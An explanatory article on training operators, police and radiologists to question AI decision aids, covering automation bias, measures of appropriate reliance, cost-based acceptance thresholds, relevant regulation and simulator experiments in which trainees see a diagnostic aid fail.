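# Training decision-makers to challenge AI recommendations: scenario exercises and healthy scepticism

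## Why officers are trained to question AI recommendations

A decision aid is an automated or AI system that gives a person an alert, an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Air-defence crews, police investigators and radiologists all work with such aids. Their employers want them to accept the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and some try to teach this through warnings, courses and simulated scenarios in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong. The aim is healthy scepticism. A person who has it can tell good advice from bad, and decides how readily to follow advice based on how reliable the aid is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

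Target identification in air defence is a long-standing military case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis systems, which detect aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors against them. Each detected object becomes a "track", which must be labelled friend, unknown or hostile. In manual mode, an operator chooses the label from the object's position and speed, its electronic emissions and its reply to an automatic query called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). In automatic identification mode, the software chooses it from the same kinds of evidence. With a further setting, the system also ranks the threatening tracks and a human decides whether to fire, which makes the system a decision aid in the strict sense. In the fully automatic setting, the system fires unless a human stops it.

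Breast screening is a civilian example of how AI support can help. A radiologist reads a mammogram and assigns it a category on a standard scale, BI-RADS, according to how suspicious it looks. Software can suggest the category or point to a suspicious area. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload was 44% lower. A radiologist who dismissed everything such a system flagged would lose these benefits.

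People who write about human control of AI often ask that the user be able to interpret, challenge and override the output. To interpret an output, the user must know what evidence lies behind it. A "hostile" label is an inference, and its inputs can fail. A US Navy training manual of 1991, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned crews that a missing reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal might only mean faulty IFF equipment. To challenge an output, the user needs a second, independent source to test it against, time to consult that source and enough skill to read it. The manual told crews to put as many air units as possible onto the doubtful contact, and to assume it was an enemy if time ran short.

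Overriding an AI recommendation requires authority and a working control. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, lists the belief that operators have either one among the common wrong assumptions about human oversight. The user must also be willing to take responsibility for the result. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Training can give users knowledge and practice, but it cannot give them a second sensor or the authority to refuse.

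### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of checking for oneself. It can occur without AI, as in Kahn and colleagues' example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Despite substantial evidence of a software fault, the people who relied on the system found it easier to believe in hundreds of thefts.

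The bias produces two kinds of error. One is the commission error, in which an operator follows a wrong recommendation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a human operator had confirmed the engagement.

An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the aid gave no alert. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, Taib and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers examine 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% of cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and its test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so the size of the drop may not carry over to practice.

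Complacency means checking an aid less than its reliability and the stakes call for, whether or not it leads to harm. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote that while trying out the company's Autopilot driving system he had driven past motorway exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He had no accident. Weeks later a driver who was watching a film died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

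The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more reliable. For example, a radiologist might ignore a program's warnings after one false alarm, even though the program has a better record than the radiologist. Real cases are harder to identify because outsiders seldom know why someone disregarded advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), also covered in Sánchez's review, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this, and using the model poorly would also explain the result.

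The best-known military case is uncertain in the same way. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. Kahn and colleagues present this as harm from a bias against the automation. However, the crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and seems to have missed the information altogether, rather than considered and rejected it.

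Patriot and Aegis are a useful comparison because the Army and Navy trained their crews in opposite ways. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that the Army's air-defence training consisted of "rote drills" when it should have exercised crews' judgement. Navy manuals told Aegis crews that parts of the system were prone to failure, and several qualified sailors shared the work of identifying a track. The Army's worst accidents with Patriot came from too much trust in the system, while the Navy's worst with Aegis happened because a crew did not use correct information. A handful of accidents fifteen years apart is too little evidence to attribute this difference to training. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot accidents in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures that included the displays,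 the software and the operating protocols.

### Experience is not enough

There would be little need for special training if experienced professionals could recognise bad advice on their own. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system, though no AI produced it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

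| Readers | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that put an image in too high a category, which in a clinic would tend to lead to unnecessary follow-up.

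These percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes in daily work. Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of AI systems in clinical use, and that the readers' answers had no consequences. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had not compared these readings with readings done without AI. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap arose because wrong suggestions reduced accuracy and how much because correct ones improved it. The results still show that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong suggestions.

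The ten correct suggestions at the start also, in effect, trained people to trust the system, much as a demonstration in which everything works does for a new user.

Some of the weakness may have little to do with AI. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. If people who are unsure tend to defer to advice from any source, a course on how AI works may address only part of the problem.

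### Why rules call for training

Training is one of several possible remedies for automation bias. Kahn and colleagues trace the bias to the user, the system's design and the surrounding organisation, and recommend action on all three. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch's suggestions include displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

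Rule-makers still call for training, probably because they want people to remain responsible for decisions. Someone who must answer for a decision needs to be capable of making it. Rule-makers can also require training at any army or hospital, whatever product it has bought.

The most direct statement for armed forces is the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls on states to train personnel who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limits, can judge its use in context and are less prone to automation bias.

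A similar demand appears in talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is working on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains three relevant provisions:

- States should ensure "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and the responsible chain of command.
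- States should take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias as far as possible.
- States should train personnel to understand the capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomous functions in the circumstances in which they expect to use it.

All three use "should", whereas the draft's main prohibitions begin "It is prohibited" and several of its duties on accountability use "must". The second leaves the choice of measures open, so the draft, unlike the Declaration, never presents training as the remedy for automation bias. The draft also covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It therefore doesn't cover an officer who receives a recommended target from an advisory system and then decides, although this is the typical user of a decision aid.

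Agreement on the draft is provisional, and it is unclear whether it will become legally binding. In March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged the group in *Box IV* (2026) to make the section with the first two provisions legally binding. In November, opposition from the United States and Russia kept a conference from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the compromise left open whether any future measures would bind states.

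The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does cover police services and hospitals, and three of its articles are relevant here.

Article 14 concerns human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in policing and medicine. The July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from camera footage, at least two competent and trained people must separately confirm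 a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities may skip the second check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26* page) and to give them the support they need.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and users of AI generally, not just those of high-risk systems. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since 27 July 2026, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

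The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, but did not reword either article. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation, which according to Sánchez includes most AI-enabled medical devices. For high-risk systems that public authorities already have in service by then, the final deadline is 2 August 2030. At the end of 2026, therefore, only the weakest of the three duties applies.

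Even once the Act fully applies, its requirement of awareness may be hard to enforce. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions how a court or regulator would enforce it, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness also doesn't guarantee that a person will reject a wrong recommendation.

None of these instruments sets a standard for the decisions a trained person should make. They rest on the assumption that training improves decisions, so evidence is needed on whether it changes them and in which direction. Trainees might learn to define automation bias and still decide exactly as before. They might reject more incorrect advice while still accepting correct advice, which is the intended result. Or they might reject more advice of every kind, in which case an air-defence crew would fire on fewer friendly aircraft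 but let more missiles through. The number of overrides would rise in both of the last two cases, so a useful test has to record how trainees respond to both correct and incorrect advice.

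## What healthy scepticism means and how it is measured

Military writers use "healthy scepticism" to describe an attitude that commanders should bring to AI. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal about nuclear command, recommends a degree of it and proposes scenario exercises in which commanders practise how to "interpret, challenge, and refine" an AI system's output. Scepticism in this sense means applying contextual judgement, geopolitical awareness and ethical consideration before deciding, rather than rejecting recommendations. The article warns against both disregarding valuable AI-generated intelligence and relying on it too much.

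The article does not specify how sure a commander should be before following a recommendation, or how an instructor could tell whether the training had worked. In one of its historical cases, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a warning of incoming American missiles in 1983. An officer who distrusted every warning would have made the same decision, so the decision alone does not show whether Petrov's scepticism was healthy.

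### Four outcomes

A recommendation can be correct or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it. This gives four outcomes.

| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

An examiner can score the absence of an alert from an aid as advice that nothing is wrong, so overreliance includes omission errors as well as commission errors.

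A fall in overreliance does not by itself show healthy scepticism, because a trainee can reach zero overreliance by rejecting every recommendation. Researchers don't always report underreliance as well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, although some studies used other measures that partly overlap with these.

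Several other common measures have similar gaps. Eight of the studies recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Both figures can rise because people accept more advice, good or bad. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which depends heavily on the aid. A person who copies an aid that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without using any judgement.

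Asking people how much they trust a system does not measure whether they rely on it too much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. Trust influences it, but so do other motives, such as saving time or reducing workload. A tired operator might express strong doubts about a system and still confirm everything it recommends.

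### Counting only disagreements

The four outcomes do not show whether the advice made any difference. If a radiologist and an aid choose the same category, the radiologist may have relied on the aid or may have reached that category alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore does not infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agree. It follows a method Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which participants answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer.

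The method yields two measures. Relative self-reliance is how often a person whose first answer is right keeps it when the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often a person whose first answer is wrong switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right. For example, if the AI wrongly contradicts an officer ten times and the officer holds firm eight times, the officer's relative self-reliance is 80%. If the AI correctly contradicts the officer 20 times and the officer switches seven times, the officer's relative AI reliance is 35%.

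An officer who never changes an answer has perfect relative self-reliance and no relative AI reliance, and an officer who always gives in has the reverse. A researcher who reported only one measure could make either officer look ideal. Interventions can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had relative AI reliance between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than those whose explanations only pointed to features of the case. However, their relative self-reliance was between 0.8% and 19.8% lower than that of participants who saw no examples. The ranges are wide, but participants who saw examples seem to have become more willing to switch answers, whether or not they should have.

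*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive figures, drawn from ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it wrongly contradicted them. People in these tasks tended to keep their own answers, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions.

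The order in which people see the advice and give their answer may explain part of the contrast. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion first, whereas people who answer first may be reluctant to change their minds. An air-defence operator whose screen shows the label "hostile" from the start never forms an uninfluenced first answer, so an exercise that requires one tests a slightly different task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used the two-step method, and 20 relied on novices. The usual figures may therefore be a poor guide to how professionals behave when the advice comes first.

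### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two reasons why a person might accept less wrong advice. Suppose an officer feels more or less confident about each recommendation. On average the officer is more confident about correct ones, but some wrong recommendations look convincing and some correct ones look odd. The officer accepts any recommendation that exceeds a certain level of confidence. That level is the acceptance threshold. Discrimination is the gap between the officer's average confidence in correct advice and in wrong advice, measured against how much confidence varies from case to case. Its usual symbol is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

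d′ = z(acceptance rate for correct advice) − z(acceptance rate for wrong advice)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. An officer who accepts 84% of correct advice and 16% of wrong advice therefore has a d′ of about 2. An officer who accepts both kinds at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether that rate is 10% or 90%. The formula assumes that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of advice, which is only approximately true.

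Berger and colleagues applied the theory to disagreements between people and AI. The acceptance rate for correct advice is the relative AI reliance, and the acceptance rate for wrong advice is one minus the relative self-reliance. These rates averaged 34% and 20%, which gives a low d′ of roughly 0.4. The researchers concluded that people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong and also accepted too little advice.

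The formula fails if a trainee accepts none of the wrong advice, because z has no finite value at 0%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding half a case to the count and one case to the total. A trainee who accepted none of ten wrong recommendations would then score 0.5 out of 11, or about 4.5%. Accepting just one would lower the trainee's d′ by about 0.6, so an exercise with only ten seeded errors gives a rough estimate at best.

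The two components are easy to confuse in practice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some participants saw written explanations alongside the AI's advice. The explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the experiment presented the advice, but this gain is not evidence that participants got better at telling correct advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice also did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice.

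A threshold can also move while overall performance stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared an AI that recommends an answer with a design that supports users in working through hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but with recommendations they needed less evidence to reach a judgement and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A test that recorded only accuracy would miss this change, which could matter a great deal in a job where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

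### An example with 100 recommendations

Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations, 90 correct and 10 wrong. The table compares the officer's results before training with those after each of two imaginary courses. One course only makes the officer more distrustful, while the other makes the officer better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected (cases) | Wrong advice accepted (cases) | Total errors | d′ |
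|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 70% | 4.5 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 1.1 |
| After training in distrust | 80% | 39% | 18.0 | 3.9 | 21.9 | 1.1 |
| After training in discrimination | 93% | 35% | 6.3 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 1.9 |

The course in distrust reduces overreliance by 44%, from 7.0 cases to 3.9, but the officer now makes nearly twice as many errors overall. This is because wrong advice is rare and the extra suspicion falls mostly on correct advice. The officer has become no better at telling correct advice from wrong, yet the course would look like a success if its organisers published only the fall in overreliance. Training against misinformation can similarly make people doubt true and false headlines alike.

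The course in discrimination reduces overreliance by slightly more, and the officer rejects only 1.8 more correct recommendations than before. Measuring overreliance alone would barely distinguish the two courses. The difference is clear in the acceptance rate for correct advice, which is 93% after the course in discrimination and 80% after the other.

These totals give every error the same weight. They also count an officer who rejects wrong advice as having made the right decision. That is correct if there are only two options, but an operator who rightly rejects the label "hostile" must still choose between "friend" and "unknown", and may choose wrongly. An exercise with more than two possible answers therefore has to score the final decision as well as the response to the advice.

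### How sure a person needs to be

The right acceptance threshold depends on what each error costs. Let C1 be the cost of accepting wrong advice, C2 the cost of rejecting correct advice, and p the probability that a particular recommendation is correct. Accepting it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the officer pays C1 only if the advice is wrong. Rejecting it carries an expected cost of p × C2. Accepting is the better choice when

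(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If accepting wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting right advice, the officer should accept any recommendation that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm, the officer should be at least 80% sure the recommendation is right before accepting it, and if it does nine times as much, at least 90% sure.

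How sure a crew should be before accepting a recommendation depends on the harm that wrongly accepting or rejecting it would do, and this can differ between recommendations from the same system. Suppose a commander considers it four times as bad to shoot down a friendly aircraft as to let an enemy missile through. The crew should then be 80% sure that the label "hostile" is correct before acting on it. Wrongly accepting the label "friend" lets the missile through, while wrongly rejecting it could lead the crew to fire on a friendly aircraft, so the crew should act on that label even if they are only slightly more than 20% sure it is correct. A general instruction to be sceptical of the software would therefore be wrong for one of the two labels.

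The probability p also differs from the aid's overall accuracy. von Felten and colleagues give the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer and so produce most of the positive results. A doctor may still be right to act on a positive result, even though it is probably wrong. At 7%, a follow-up examination is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 13 times as bad as an unnecessary examination.

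Drawing on earlier models, Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. People can misjudge any of these. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. Participants found it harder to adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice when the tool's training data contained too many dengue cases.

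The imaginary course in distrust can still be worthwhile if wrong acceptances are harmful enough. After the course, the officer makes 3.1 fewer wrong acceptances and 13.5 more wrong rejections, so total harm falls if a wrong acceptance is more than about 4.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If it is ten times as harmful, and each wrong rejection counts as one unit of harm, the total is 74.5 units for the untrained officer, 57 for the distrustful officer and 41.3 for the officer with better discrimination.

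In signal detection theory, the same shift is a change in how certain an officer must be before accepting a recommendation. The untrained officer accepts a recommendation when it has at least a 73% chance of being correct, and the distrustful officer when it has at least an 87% chance. These thresholds suit missions in which a wrong acceptance does 2.7 and 6.6 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, respectively. An evaluator therefore can't call a change in threshold good or bad until someone has decided how much weight to give each kind of error. That is a decision about values, and commanders or hospital managers should make it, not the people who run the exercise.

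### Overruling an aid that performs better than its user

In the example, an officer who accepted all 100 recommendations would make ten errors, fewer than the untrained officer's 11.5 and almost as few as the 9.8 of the officer with better discrimination. If both kinds of error are equally serious, it seems that users should rarely overrule an aid that is more accurate than they are. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the question of whether an AI that performs at a superhuman level should operate on its own.

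Such systems now exist, at least under test conditions. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in October, evaluates MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates a simulated panel of doctors. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. In each, a doctor or an AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. In the October study, the system diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, while general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

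These numbers limit how often such a physician could be right to overrule the system. The system failed on 17% of the difficult cases. Even if the physicians had solved all of those, the system would still have been right in 79% of the cases that only one side solved. A physician with no special reason to doubt the system's diagnosis should therefore accept it, unless accepting a wrong diagnosis is at least 3.8 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

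When the AI's advantage is smaller, the person may be right in many more of the cases where the two disagree. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. By the same arithmetic, the model might have been right in as few as 58% of the cases that only one side solved. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of those in which it contradicted the person. An AI's overall accuracy can therefore overstate how far to trust it when it disagrees with someone. Even so, because 62% is more than half, people would have done better to switch to the AI's answer more often than they did, provided that wrongly switching and wrongly refusing to switch were equally harmful.

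Microsoft's system outperformed general physicians, but hospitals normally refer such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) attributes this criticism to the technology site TechCrunch. The study also compared the system with doctors working separately from it, so it could not show how well doctors would judge when to overrule it.

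The main reply to the objection is that the user may have information the aid lacks. A crew member may have heard over the radio that a returning aircraft has a broken transponder, while the software registers only a missing reply. A doctor may notice confusion that nobody has entered in the patient's record. Simulated cases largely remove this advantage, because the doctor and the system get their information from the same case file. Work with real patients should be more informative. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the researchers will next test how well the system triages patients in emergency department waiting rooms.

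The reply justifies overruling the aid only when the user has such information and weighs it sensibly, so it does not justify the general preference for one's own opinion that Berger and colleagues found. In their data on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, barely better than guessing, so people would have gained just by accepting more advice, without becoming any better at judging it. On book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, accepting more advice would not have been enough, and people would have needed to be much better at telling good advice from bad.

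An organisation can also avoid asking people to judge AI advice. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and an air-defence crew with seconds to decide may not have one. The procedure was also worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The second person rejected a wrong AI answer in 47% of ties, whereas people who received the advice directly rejected it in 80%. The procedure did better overall because the AI was usually right, so it would be less attractive where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

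When one person must decide whether to accept the aid's advice, they need to override a highly accurate aid only rarely and choose those overrides well. Suppose the officer with a d′ of 1.9 kept that skill but became readier to accept advice, taking 98% of correct recommendations and 58% of wrong ones. If both kinds of error counted equally, errors per 100 recommendations would fall from 9.8 to 7.6, compared with ten from accepting everything. The officer would overrule the aid only six times in 100, and would be right about four of those times.

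## Simulator experiments that let trainees see the aid fail

Trainers can tell people that a decision aid sometimes fails, or show them a failure. Failure exposure is training in which learners experience real or staged failures of the aid. Simulators suit it because the experimenter controls when the aid fails and who sees it. The experimenter can then compare people who have seen a failure with people who have only been told that failures occur, to find out what the experience adds.

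Most of these experiments come from Dietrich Manzey's group of psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology. They used a simulated task called AutoCAMS, in which the participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system.

### The AutoCAMS simulation

Five automatic subsystems normally keep cabin conditions, such as oxygen, pressure and temperature, within a target range. Occasionally a valve leaks, jams or sticks open, or a sensor goes wrong. The participant then has to work out what broke, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds it takes.

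An automated aid called AFIRA helps with this. When it detects a fault, it sets off an alarm and displays a diagnosis, in most versions with a list of recommended steps. The participant can accept the diagnosis at once or check it first against the cabin's own readings: tank levels, gas flows and graphs of how conditions have changed. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds. Checking therefore takes some effort, and the clicks give the researchers a record of what each person looked at before deciding.

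*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, the participant must also adjust the system and watch what happens. Checking competes with other work, because the participant has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

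AFIRA can fail to raise the alarm, which may lead to an omission error, or give a wrong diagnosis, which may lead to a commission error. These failures are seeded errors, meaning mistakes that the researchers deliberately placed in the exercise at points they chose in advance.

An experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how much such an aid helps and how much harm its mistakes can do. They randomly assigned 56 engineering students to work without AFIRA or with one of three versions of it. The simplest version only gave a diagnosis, while the most automated one carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. AFIRA correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row. Students with its help identified nearly all of them, compared with about 91% for students working alone.

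AFIRA then gave one false diagnosis. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted it, although the researchers had told them that AFIRA was not perfect and to check each diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students were not clearly more or less likely to accept the false diagnosis when AFIRA did more of the work.

A student who accepted every diagnosis from the aid would have been right about 18 of the 19 faults, or 95%, slightly better than the students working alone. A warning had not been enough to make students catch the rare false diagnosis, so the group also tested whether students would catch it after seeing the aid fail in training.

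### Training with missed alarms

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students who had never used the AutoCAMS simulator. In a four-hour first session, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the diagnostic aid, AFIRA, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and they should cross-check it.

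The students then practised with AFIRA for three periods of 20 minutes, during which ten faults occurred. AFIRA handled all ten correctly for half of the students, the "warned" group, but missed two for the other half, the "exposed" group. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and after each period the experimenter told them how well they had done, so that nobody in the exposed group could overlook the failures. The paper doesn't say outright that the researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

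The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed the instructions, which left 23.

| Behaviour in the test | Exposed group | Warned group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, with no alarm showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
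| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The last two rows give the average for all students, because the groups barely differed.

At the first missed alarm, the percentages correspond to two of 11 exposed students and eight of ten warned students, so the count seems to leave out two people. Even with such small numbers, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The likely reason is that exposed students opened about a third more readings while AFIRA was silent (first row of the table), which gave them a better chance of spotting a problem it had missed.

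By the second missed alarm, the warned students had almost caught up with the exposed group. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the exposed students had learned from two in training. The exposed students did no better on the second fault than on the first, which suggests that the second wasn't just easier to notice.

If that is right, this training helps because the first failure happens in an exercise instead of on the job. That could matter a great deal where a first failure might kill someone. It may matter even more in jobs where people rarely find out that the aid has failed. In AutoCAMS, an uncorrected fault soon pushes the cabin's readings far out of range, but a radiologist who overlooks a cancer because the software did not mark it may not find out for years, if ever, and so may learn nothing from the failure.

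Exposure to missed alarms did not protect students against the false diagnosis, which about 17 of the 23 followed. But the false diagnosis came last, after the warned students had also met missed alarms, which weakens the comparison between the groups. The first nine faults, before AFIRA had failed in the test, give better evidence. During these, exposed students watched the cabin more closely than warned students when AFIRA was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly.

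Students who checked more during those nine faults were more likely to catch the false diagnosis later. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who followed it. However, about a fifth of the students who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

Bahner and colleagues think it desirable that the students' suspicion was so specific, because someone who has learned that an aid misses faults has no particular reason to doubt its diagnoses. This is a good argument when the aid's weaknesses are known, but it is less reassuring for a trainer preparing people for failures nobody has seen yet. On this evidence, an air-defence crew that had practised only with aircraft the system failed to detect might still accept a wrong "hostile" label.

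The researchers recommend that training include failures of each of the aid's functions. This is practical for AFIRA, which has an alarm and a diagnosis. It would be harder to do with a language model that a doctor uses to summarise notes, suggest diagnoses and answer questions about drugs, because each task can go wrong in many ways.

As a contrast, Bahner and colleagues cite 1996 work by Muir and Moray, who found that distrust spread from one function of a system to others. Trainers therefore can't assume that a staged failure will reduce trust only in the function that failed.

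### Training with false diagnoses

In companion work, the Berlin group staged false diagnoses during training instead of missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that participants who had met false diagnoses checked AFIRA's later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but did not look at more readings while it was silent. This is the reverse of what happened after training with missed alarms, which makes it more credible that the effect is specific to the type of failure staged, although the finding about silence came from an exploratory analysis.

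The companion experiment also had only 24 participants. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of them, or about five people, followed a false diagnosis in the test. With so few errors, only a very large difference between the exposed and warned groups would be detectable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that seeing the aid fail increases checking, but weak evidence that it prevents commission errors.

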